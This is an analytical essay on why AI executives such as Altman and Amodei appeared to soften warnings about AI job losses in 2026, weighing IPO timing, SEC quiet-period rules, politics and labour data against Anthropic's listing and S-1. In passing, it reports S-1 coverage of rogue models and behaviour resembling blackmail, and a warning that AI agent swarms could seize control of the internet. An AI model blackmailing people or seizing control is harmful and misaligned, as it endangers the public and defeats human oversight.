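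The press repeated the second answer more often. PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions* included both, but Tech Brew quoted only "bad business", and Wallstreetcn reported Autor's "may have realized" as fact. Autor did not mention share sales in either answer. A frightening message could be bad business because it puts off customers, voters or investors, and he did not say which he meant.

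Bindley's strongest statistic compared two figures from EY-Parthenon, the strategy consulting arm of the accounting firm EY, that do not measure the same thing. She reported that the share of chief executives who expected AI to bring significant cuts in headcount had fallen from around 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. But in EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026), the 20% are chief executives who expect AI to reduce hiring.

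The question behind that figure appears in EY-Parthenon's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026). EY-Parthenon asked 1,200 chief executives how AI would change their workforce strategy over three years and let them pick up to two of seven answers, including "Reducing hiring in certain roles". A chief executive who expected to redesign jobs, retrain staff and hire fewer people could not choose all three. The two-answer limit probably lowered the figure and the milder wording probably raised it, so the size of the fall since January 2025 is uncertain.

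EY's *CEOs double down on AI, transformation and M&A to drive growth* (January 2026) reports that the share of chief executives who thought AI investment would reduce headcount fell from 46% in January 2025 to 24% in December 2025. Chief executives in many industries had become much less likely to expect job cuts at least five months before Altman spoke in Sydney, and most of them did not run an AI company that they could take public.

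### How an IPO could change what executives say

An IPO sells shares to pension funds, mutual funds and anyone with a brokerage account, while a private funding round sells them to a fairly small group of professional investors. Bob Hutchins, an AI strategy consultant quoted by Wallstreetcn, said chief executives were addressing the technology press in 2025, when bold claims were well received, but by 2026 were addressing bankers, small investors and a public that was fed up. The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* put it more bluntly, saying "you do not sell a jobs apocalypse to retail investors".

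Neither article quotes an investor who felt that way, but the idea is reasonable. A pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies. If a fifth of the workforce lost their jobs, the shops, banks and carmakers in its portfolio would lose customers. A venture capital fund that owns a few AI companies would be less exposed to those losses. Even so, the pension fund might want shares in a company whose software saved employers so much money.

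US law also restricts publicity around a share sale. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) website for investors, the law does not define "quiet period", but people use the term for the time around the filing of a registration statement, lasting at least until SEC staff declare the statement "effective", which clears the company to sell its shares. During that time, the company must ensure that any "offer" of the shares follows the rules. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". According to an older SEC page, *Quiet Period*, the limits apply to "a company and related parties", so a chief executive cannot avoid them by speaking for himself.

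The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, to include publicity that stirs up interest in a company's shares. A confidential draft S-1 does not count as a filing for this purpose, so in June and July both companies were still in the first stage of the process, when the law forbids any offer to the general public. They could still discuss their ordinary business and, under Rule 163B, sound out large investors. A legal guide from that June by Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) covers both exceptions.

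Altman gave two television interviews during this stage. On 1 June, the day Anthropic announced its draft S-1, he told CNBC (2026) that going public was "a financing event" and that OpenAI was not focused on the timing. On 9 July, when CNBC (2026) asked whether OpenAI would list that year, he answered "I don't know". He said much more about jobs and OpenAI's products. The rules gave him a reason to say little about a share sale, but not to be cheerful about employment.

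Disclosure rules give a company's lawyers good reason to include a warning about mass job losses in its S-1. If the S-1's list of risks misstates or leaves out something important, buyers can sue the company and the people who signed the filing, including the chief executive. Mass job losses would endanger an AI company as well as workers, because governments might tax or restrict it, towns might refuse its data centres, and people without a salary might cancel their subscriptions. Shareholders who lost money that way would look for a warning in the S-1, and they would be much less likely to sue over a warning that did not come true.

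Executives' spoken remarks can also create legal risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray says in *Communications During an IPO* that a company can be liable for important misstatements even when it is only sounding out investors, and advises keeping such conversations consistent with the registration statement. If Altman had promised that AI would not destroy jobs and OpenAI then warned in its S-1 that it might, a lawyer for disappointed shareholders could quote both statements against the company.

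Altman made no such promise. On 1 June he said "I'm not sure" before giving any reasons for optimism, and on 9 July he spoke only of job losses "that I can see so far". A careful lawyer would want these hedges, but an honest person with doubts would also use them. An IPO creates both commercial pressure to reassure people and legal pressure to warn them, and the IPO-timing interpretation is based only on the commercial pressure.

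### The case for investors as the motive

AFP made the argument briefly, writing that the two IPOs "will require broad buy-in from investors to succeed". The timing fits, and both companies had a great deal of money at stake. But the warnings about jobs had not deterred private investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May even though its chief executive was the industry's best-known pessimist about jobs. Public-market investors may be more easily deterred, but the articles offer no evidence of this.

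Amodei's behaviour is a bigger problem for the share-listing explanation, because he warned again of lasting job losses nine days after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1. Jassy is a problem too, since Amazon has been a listed company for decades. Listed companies must also please their shareholders, but that is a different explanation from the approaching IPOs.

### Corporate customers

By the summer, companies that bought AI were questioning how much they spent on it. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that this was the first year in which customers' spending on AI had been "a big topic", and that OpenAI wanted to be the "best ROI [return on investment] partner for enterprises". He said its newest model was 54% more efficient than others on coding tasks in its use of tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. Bindley cited a survey by the consulting firm Emergn in which around 20% of US leaders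 said the reports they received on AI projects made the projects look better than they were. Companies that want a return on their AI spending need employees to make the tools work, and employees who expect the tools to replace them have little reason to help.

But customers who are worried about costs also want savings, and wages are usually the largest saving available. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2, it said the model outperformed professionals across 44 occupations, presumably because it thought the claim would help sell the model. When CNBC's David Faber reminded Altman of the claim on 1 June, Altman replied that he wished OpenAI had said "small tasks in 44 occupations". A wish to please customers can therefore explain alarming statements as well as soft ones, and the explanation is incomplete without a reason why customers preferred the soft ones in 2026.

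### Public hostility and politics

Executives came closest to admitting a motive when they talked about public opinion. In 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said it was important to "really be straight up" about which groups of workers AI might displace. In 2026 he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that the industry needed to do "a much better job" of explaining why AI would be good for people. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* juxtaposed the 2025 and 2026 remarks.

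Altman made a similar complaint on 1 June. Faber interviewed him in Saline, Michigan, at the site of an OpenAI data centre that may cost $50 billion, and asked about the backlash against AI. Altman said people were hearing AI companies predict the end of most jobs and offer "some basic income" in return. He called this "a terrible message". He did not think the industry had failed to explain AI's benefits. People believed AI would cure diseases, he said, but they wanted to know what their own role in the future would be.

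Altman had reason to worry about public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than half of Americans were concerned that AI would put someone in their household out of work. NBC found that 26% viewed AI positively and nearly twice as many viewed it negatively. In a May Economist/YouGov poll that Griffiths cited, 71% thought AI was developing too quickly. Opposition also had practical effects, because AI companies need data centres and local governments can block them. In June, Seattle passed a one-year moratorium on new ones. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies leadership at the Wharton School, told Bindley there was "a political component" behind what the executives were trying to do.

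Public hostility explains the softer tone at Microsoft and Amazon as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it fits the dates better than the IPOs do. Altman's complaints about "jobs doomerism" began around the start of May, a few weeks after the attack on his house and before the leak of OpenAI's filing plans. But hostility would also make the companies less valuable to shareholders, so an executive worried about an IPO would have the same reason to calm the public. The explanation also fits Altman much better than Amodei, who wrote in June that AI did not need better marketing. Even Altman did not only reassure people, since he told Faber they were "right to be anxious".

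### The labour data

Autor also suggested, more charitably, that executives had looked at the labour market and changed their minds. Most studies available by then had found little sign of damage, and AFP noted that the European Central Bank had recently reached the same conclusion. This explanation requires no hidden motive and matches what Altman said in Sydney.

The data had been reassuring all along, as OpenAI's Brad Lightcap pointed out in June 2025, yet Altman was still predicting a painful few years in March 2026. Each further month without much damage is a reason to worry a little less, so the data could explain a gradual change, but not why his emphasis changed so much between March and May. The data also don't settle what will happen in the longer term, and Amodei has continued to issue warnings.

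### Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic

When Axios described "warring camps" in May, it had one new quotation from each company. Altman's later interviews support the description better. On 1 June he mocked the kind of AI company that says "50 percent of jobs are going to go away" and also expects to be "the most valuable company in the world". He named nobody, but the 50% figure is Amodei's, who applied it to entry-level jobs, and Anthropic's valuation had overtaken OpenAI's four days earlier. On 9 July Altman mentioned the 50% prediction again, adding "or whatever".

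Altman clearly enjoys contrasting himself with Amodei, and he has a commercial reason to do so. This rivalry can explain why he sounds more hopeful than Amodei, but not why he sounded more hopeful in May than in March, since he and Lightcap had already rejected Amodei's forecast in front of a live audience in June 2025. Rivalry also gives Amodei a reason to keep his distance from Altman, but on 5 May Amodei had borrowed an argument from the optimists.

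### Altman's own account

Faber asked Altman what had changed his mind. Altman said the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were "also the ones hiring the most", while the ones talking about AI layoffs were generally adopting it the least. He said he had also underestimated how "jagged" the models would be. They did some things "incredibly well" but were poor at supervising long, complicated tasks, so skilled people using them could do far more than either could alone. Finally, he repeated his point from Sydney that people like dealing with people. Customers want to talk to someone at the company, he said, and most audiences want to know about the person behind what they watch.

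Kharazian and colleagues soon provided some support for Altman's claim about hiring, although the heavy spenders in their study were mostly small firms. His claim about layoffs is hard to reconcile with the customer service cuts at Salesforce. The companies he knows are also not a fair sample, because OpenAI's keenest customers probably include many fast-growing start-ups.

On 28 July Altman applied the preference for people to his own job, saying on the podcast Invest Like the Best that the world wants to know who is responsible for a company's decisions and that people "don't really want an AI CEO". The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* pointed out that he had said it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". He made that remark to an audience on 17 October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion,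 and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

The Next Web found the contrast suspicious, since a message that humans are irreplaceable suits a man whose products are blamed for layoffs. But the October remark also helps Altman, because it shows he once held a more extreme view about replacing people, which makes it more believable that he later changed his mind.

His explanation is less convincing. People already preferred dealing with other people before 2026, and that preference does little to protect routine office jobs. The models' weakness at long tasks, one of his main reasons for optimism, protects many more jobs, including junior ones, but his own predictions suggest it may be temporary. In the same CNBC interview, Altman said that "very soon" an AI would run constantly in the background of people's work, and he imagined one that would read everything inside OpenAI and advise him on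 what to do.

Fortune (2026) reported that Huang was still making his own version of the optimistic case that week, arguing that a job has a purpose and that the purpose "has many tasks". The same article, published seven weeks after Amodei's June essay, repeated that Amodei had walked back his prediction.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these motives probably operated at once, and they all predict a soft tone as long as circumstances stay the same. Their predictions could differ after July, when one company might list before the other, the congressional elections of 3 November would test the politics of AI, and new labour figures would arrive every month.

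The statements executives choose to make in their own words, and the dates of those statements, are more informative than silence just before an IPO or a warning about jobs in an S-1. Those two would be of little use as evidence, because the quiet period encourages silence whatever an executive believes, and lawyers would want the warning in any case.

| Explanation | What it predicts after July 2026 | What would count against it |
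|---|---|---|
| Appeal to investors | Altman and Amodei become more reassuring as their own IPOs approach, and less so once an IPO is over or far off | Amodei repeats his warnings shortly before Anthropic sells shares, or Altman stays just as hopeful after a postponement |
| Appeal to corporate customers | Both companies talk about productivity and value for money, whatever happens to the IPOs | Either company goes back to advertising AI as a replacement for staff |
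| Public hostility and politics | Executives across the industry become more reassuring as opposition grows, above all before the elections | Warnings become louder while the polls get worse |
| Labour data | The tone at both companies follows hiring and unemployment | The tone changes when the data have not, or stays the same when they get much worse |
| Rivalry | Altman goes on attacking Anthropic's forecasts, and the two companies stay apart on jobs | They adopt a common position |
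| Altman's own account | Altman stays hopeful and gives the same reasons, with or without an IPO | He returns to his old warnings although people still prefer people and the models still fail at long tasks |

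## What happened when the share sales came

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, while OpenAI had still not listed by early December. If the two chief executives softened their warnings to please investors, Amodei should have sounded most reassuring in the autumn, weeks before Anthropic's share sale. Altman should have had less reason to reassure anyone as OpenAI's sale became more distant.

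### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June, and OpenAI announced a week later that it had submitted one too. Anthropic then moved faster. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was taking questions from potential investors in San Francisco before the company made its S-1 public, according to a CNBC report that Gizmodo summarised. Anthropic published the filing on 26 October and listed the following month.

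The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, an opinion article for Fortune, Pejic (2026) called it the largest stock exchange debut ever and wrote that it raised $107 billion, including a private placement (a sale to selected investors). He also wrote that the market had expected a valuation of $2 trillion. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026), published on 9 November, said the expected valuation was at least $1.5 trillion, so how disappointing the price was depends on which forecast one uses.

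Either way, it was about 55% above the $965 billion valuation at which private investors had bought in late May. Amodei's warnings about jobs don't seem to have frightened public investors away, though nobody can know what the price would have been if he had been more optimistic. The shares rose on the first day, slumped, and then climbed from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December.

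OpenAI had warned in June that its own listing "may be a while", and it has reportedly postponed it to 2027. Pejic attributes the delay mostly to OpenAI's finances. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times as large, although the two companies' accounts are not strictly comparable. He thought investors would buy OpenAI's shares only at a heavy discount, which would probably mean a valuation far below the $1.25 trillion it had most recently sought from private investors, a target it had already reduced. He also mentioned higher interest rates and a growing political backlash against AI, but nothing Altman had said about jobs.

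### Jobs in Anthropic's S-1

In May the newsletter Market Briefs proposed waiting for the IPO papers to see how OpenAI described AI's effect on jobs. OpenAI's draft is still confidential, so for now this test can be applied only to Anthropic.

Anthropic's list of risks runs to about 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, an article for Axios. The next longest in her comparison of selected technology IPOs was Quantinuum's, at 50,400 words, and Meta's was 15,600. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the risks fill 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX's risks had filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%.

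Mills and Ortutay wrote about rogue models, chemical weapons and behaviour resembling blackmail, but neither mentioned job displacement, which is also one of the risks in Anthropic's prospectus. The clearest account of how Anthropic treats it is *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, a Fortune commentary by Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School. He listed job displacement among several harms that appear in the prospectus "as they might become a cost to Anthropic". On his reading, Anthropic told investors that the loss of other people's jobs could harm its own business.

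Most of the passages that reporters quoted describe risks in terms of harm to Anthropic's business. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that all the listed risks "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition" and results. Where Anthropic warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, it named regulation and "reputational harm" among the consequences. CNBC's sources had said beforehand that hostility to AI and data centres would be a "key risk factor", and Ortutay found that the filing listed opposition to data centres as a risk because it could lead to new rules or charges that make it harder for Anthropic to do business.

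Chakravorti's claim that "all such harms" appear as costs to Anthropic is slightly too strong, because one sentence in the filing describes a harm to other people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted Anthropic as writing that AI could concentrate power and wealth "in ways that could erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". The sentence concerns wealth, not employment, and is close to what Chris Olah had told the Vatican about a handful of wealthy countries keeping the gains.

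Anthropic's optimistic passages also bear on jobs. It told investors that the ability to "reason, analyze, synthesize, decide, and create is producible at scale", and that this would transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity had. That prospect may appeal less to people paid to analyse and decide than to shareholders. In January Amodei had called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", which is much the same idea, although the pitch to investors did not use the word "labor".

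None of this reveals much about what Anthropic's leaders expect to happen to jobs. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cited Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, who said that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Suppose a company's lawyers would include a warning about job losses 95% of the time if the chief executive expected such losses, and 90% of the time if he didn't. Finding the warning would then raise the odds that he expects them by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.06, while finding it missing would halve those odds.

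Candour about AI's dangers also carries legal risks. In September the website The State of AI argued that if Anthropic described catastrophic risk as frankly as its staff do, it would arm "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator", and that if it played the risk down, one of its senior safety researchers would be on record contradicting it. Anthropic apparently saw the first problem too, because Chakravorti found that it had warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A cautious lawyer would therefore have wanted Anthropic to put its warnings in the S-1 and make as few as possible elsewhere.

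### Criticism of the S-1

Chakravorti mainly complained that Anthropic had listed the ways AI could hurt its shareholders but ignored the harm its products could do to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he had compiled in research with Oxfam. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and did not mention deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they let software exercise it for them. One of his examples is a Polish doctor whose skills eroded this way.

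He proposed that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". It would have to explain who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. He thought Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation supported the idea, because Delaware requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects.

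Much of this is a complaint about prospectuses in general, which are meant to tell buyers how they could lose money. Chakravorti seems to accept that purpose, since he wants a separate document rather than a rewritten prospectus. Anthropic had also written at length about harm to workers in the plans it published in June for unemployment of 10% and higher.

A better criticism is that the prospectus left deskilling off its list, which matters for junior jobs. In July, Anthropic's Peter McCrory had argued that AI makes human expertise more valuable. But people usually become experts by spending some years on the sort of work that companies now give to Claude. If fewer people do that work, there will eventually be fewer experts to get good results from the software. That is a risk to Anthropic's shareholders as well as to graduates, so by the prospectus's own standard it should have been listed.

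Mills called the S-1 "an unusually candid warning". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes detailed commentaries on AI, had nearly the opposite impression. He judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and wanted to sound "as much as possible like a normal company". He objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

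The passage ABC News quoted supports Mowshowitz's point about the grammar. It begins "Concerns have been raised", including some "within our organization". Nolan reports that Amodei himself puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which a reader would not guess from this passage. Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because she compared Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while he compared its account of the danger with what he thinks an honest one would contain.

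Mowshowitz was concerned with extinction, not employment, but one of his other observations affects the argument about jobs. He described Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. In July McCrory, who works at Anthropic, had named automated research as something that could undo his findings about human expertise. Three months later Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its models "increasingly perform our research" and, on Mowshowitz's reading, that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop.

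The Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank, focused on who would own the gains. Its president, Elizabeth Wilkins, asked four policy specialists, including Molly Kinder, formerly of Brookings, whether workers "could possibly benefit" from an IPO in an increasingly risky industry. She first asked about ownership and control, and which single change would do most for accountability. The options she offered included new duties for Anthropic as a public benefit corporation and public stakes in AI companies of the kind Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed.

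In June, Anthropic had made a related proposal for investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. Ownership would have to be very widespread to do much for someone out of work. If the public owned half of Anthropic, that half would be worth $750 billion at the offer price, or about $2,200 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, which would cover a few weeks' pay. The stake would be worth more if AI replaced as much labour as Amodei fears, because Anthropic would presumably be much larger, but the shares might take years to gain that value.

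### Amodei's warnings, new and recirculated

Anthropic's voluntary statements are more informative than its S-1, and it made one in September. In *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Jassem (2026) reported that Anthropic had outlined how the US job market could change under three levels of AI disruption. The article appeared on 22 September, almost five weeks before the company made its S-1 public. According to its headline, one in five white-collar jobs could go in four years.

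That could be as large a loss as half of entry-level white-collar jobs, because the two figures cover different groups. If entry-level posts made up 40% of white-collar work, and half of them disappeared while every senior employee stayed, the loss would be one in five. The dates are also close, since four years from September 2026 is autumn 2030, a few months after the outer limit of Amodei's 2025 forecast. A set of scenarios commits the company to less than a forecast does, and in June Anthropic had prepared policies for three levels of unemployment. Still, a company that wanted investors to stop thinking about mass unemployment would probably not have given a newspaper the material for that headline.

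According to Ortutay, Amodei also warned in September that AI might be only six to twelve months from being able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet. The warning was not about jobs, but it was a strange thing to tell the public shortly before a share sale if the aim was to keep investors calm.

In November, two outlets reported that Anthropic's chief executive was again warning about entry-level office jobs over the next five years. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026), the first of the two reports, appeared on the cryptocurrency site Brave New Coin on 3 November. It relied on a post on X and on a Fox News interview that it dated to 19 May 2026. If that date is right, the remarks were already more than five months old.

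They may be older still. In the interview, Amodei put AI "at the level of a smart college student and reaching beyond that". That would be a modest description of the systems of November 2026, which Ortutay described as solving problems beyond human capacity, and it fits 2025 at least as well as May 2026. If Ishtiaque's date is right, though, it is awkward for Fortune, because Amodei would have told Fox News that AI's ability to summarise documents and put together financial reports worried him "a lot" exactly a week before Rogelberg wrote that Amodei was walking back his predictions.

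A caption in Ishtiaque's article attributes to Anthropic the finding that 75% of businesses already use AI to automate entire workflows. But McCrory had written in July that only about 20% of US companies used AI in any part of their business, so the 75% figure can't apply to businesses in general. It may apply to businesses that already pay for Claude.

The second report, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026), appeared on 25 November, after Anthropic had filed its public S-1. The source of this warning is less clear. It is probably the forecast Amodei gave Axios in May 2025, since both concern entry-level white-collar jobs and a jump in unemployment within five years. Entrepreneur's *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup* was already repeating that forecast later in 2025. Without a date and place for a new remark, it would be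 unwise to count the warning as something Amodei chose to say around the time of the listing.

Repeating the forecast in this way also moves its deadline. Five years from May 2025 is May 2030, but when an outlet prints "within five years" as news in November 2026, readers will take the deadline to be November 2031. If outlets do this every year, the prediction can never fail because its deadline keeps moving.

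On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reported that Amodei said risks to employment might limit how fast the United States deploys AI, and that he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry. The report is very short, so it is thin evidence, but this looks like a new point, different from the one he made to Axios in 2025. It is closer to his company's June proposal for rules on the pace of displacement that would bind every company at once. His objection to a unilateral pause presumably extends the same idea to countries.

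### Altman at Stanford

Altman's main comments on jobs that autumn came in an interview with Stanford's Graduate School of Business in the second half of October. Fore (2026) reported them in the Fortune article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* on 28 October, two days after Anthropic published its S-1. Altman said it was "totally true" that AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster than people. He said it would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today. He also cautioned that change would come more slowly than many people expected.

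He then encouraged the students to take advantage of the upheaval. He thought that people with drive and fresh ideas usually do fairly well "when the ground is shaking the most". He predicted that some companies built on OpenAI's technology would become much bigger than OpenAI. He said his "chronic disappointment" was that business students always want to do "the thing that was cool five years ago".

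Fortune's headline presented this as disappointment in Gen Z, but Altman was speaking about people taking an expensive degree at one of the world's best-known business schools. They are among the young workers best placed to start a company if their first choice of job disappears. A 22-year-old hoping for a junior post in an accounts department, the sort of job Altman had been discussing in Sydney, is in a much weaker position.

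Fore treated the remarks mainly as career advice. He supported them with the 5.7 million applications Americans filed in 2025 to start new businesses, the most in the two decades the Census Bureau has counted them. But an application may not lead to a business, and people who can't find a job may file one too, so a record number could be a sign of trouble as well as of opportunity. Fore opened by saying that, according to Altman, the disruption was "only getting started", though five months earlier Fortune had run a headline about Altman walking back his predictions.

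Altman's "wide swaths" remark is consistent with what he said in Sydney, though it is harsher than anything he was quoted as saying about jobs there. It is also very close to what he told the Federal Reserve in July 2025, when he expected "entire classes of jobs" to go and new ones to replace them. In Sydney he had retracted his expectations about pace, and at Stanford he again described the change as slower than people think. A journalist could have written a "reversal" story about either statement by quoting half of it.

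### One listing and one delay

One company listed in the autumn and the other did not. A test of whether listing affected what Altman and Amodei said would need to compare how each man's statements changed, rather than who was gloomier in September, because Amodei has been gloomier than Altman since at least 2025.

| 2026 | Progress towards an IPO | What they said about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| May | Press reports expect OpenAI to list as early as September and Anthropic to consider October | Altman is "delighted to be wrong"; Amodei describes both a hopeful and a pessimistic case |
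| June | Both companies announce confidential drafts | Amodei sees "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss; Altman is "not sure" but hopeful |
| September | Anthropic is about five weeks from publishing its S-1 | Anthropic's scenarios produce a headline about one in five white-collar jobs |
| October | Anthropic publishes its S-1; OpenAI has set no date | Altman expects AI to take over "wide swaths" of current jobs, but slowly |
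| November | Anthropic lists | Old warnings by Amodei circulate again |
| December | Anthropic's shares are trading; OpenAI is still private | Amodei says employment risks may limit the pace of deployment |

Amodei did not become more reassuring about jobs. Anthropic published its scenarios when it had the most to gain from calming investors, and after the sale he was still talking about a serious risk to employment. This is the clearest available evidence against the claim that share listings explain a more reassuring tone.

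Altman's record fits the share-listing explanation better. He sounded most hopeful in May, when reporters expected OpenAI to list within months, and used starker language in October, when no listing was expected soon. But the difference in tone is small. He was as optimistic about new work at Stanford as in Sydney, and he had started to complain about "jobs doomerism" before OpenAI's filing plans leaked. His remarks are consistent with the explanation but are weak evidence for it.

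Even the result for Amodei rests on very little evidence. The comparison covers only two companies and two men, each of whom made a handful of remarks that can be dated, to very different audiences. One frank interview with Altman in November would have changed it considerably.

OpenAI also had not given up on selling shares. It still had a draft S-1 with the regulator, and Pejic argued that Anthropic's debut would be a reference point for what investors would pay for any other company that only makes AI. Altman therefore still had a reason to care about investors' mood after OpenAI's own sale became more distant, so he was not a proper control group, which would have no such interest.

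Pejic blames the delay on heavy losses and on OpenAI's decision to put consumers ahead of businesses. He reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on API access to AI models, close to double OpenAI's share. OpenAI therefore needs to win over corporate customers, which could influence what Altman says about their employees whether or not OpenAI ever lists.

The publicity rules were also in force. A shortage of new remarks by Amodei around the listing could reflect his lawyers' advice rather than his opinions, and may help explain why some outlets were reusing his old remarks.

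More basically, nobody has established what Anthropic's investors wanted to hear. Ortutay observed that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started it in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", and the company presented the IPO as a step towards reducing those dangers. If warnings help to sell Anthropic's shares, its warnings before the sale are not evidence that it was ignoring investors. But this would not support the IPO-timing interpretation, which says that a share sale makes executives play down job losses.

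Amodei also had reasons to choose his words carefully that were unrelated to the share price. Anthropic published its S-1 eight days before the congressional elections, in a year of growing hostility to AI. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a risk to the military's supply chain, and a divided appeals panel had ruled against it in September, as Nolan reported.

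The labour market was changing too. In *1m+ missing jobs*, published by Axios on 23 November, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported that AI might be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. Slower hiring would hurt people looking for a first job before anyone else, and would give both men a reason to sound more worried by December, whether or not they had shares to sell.
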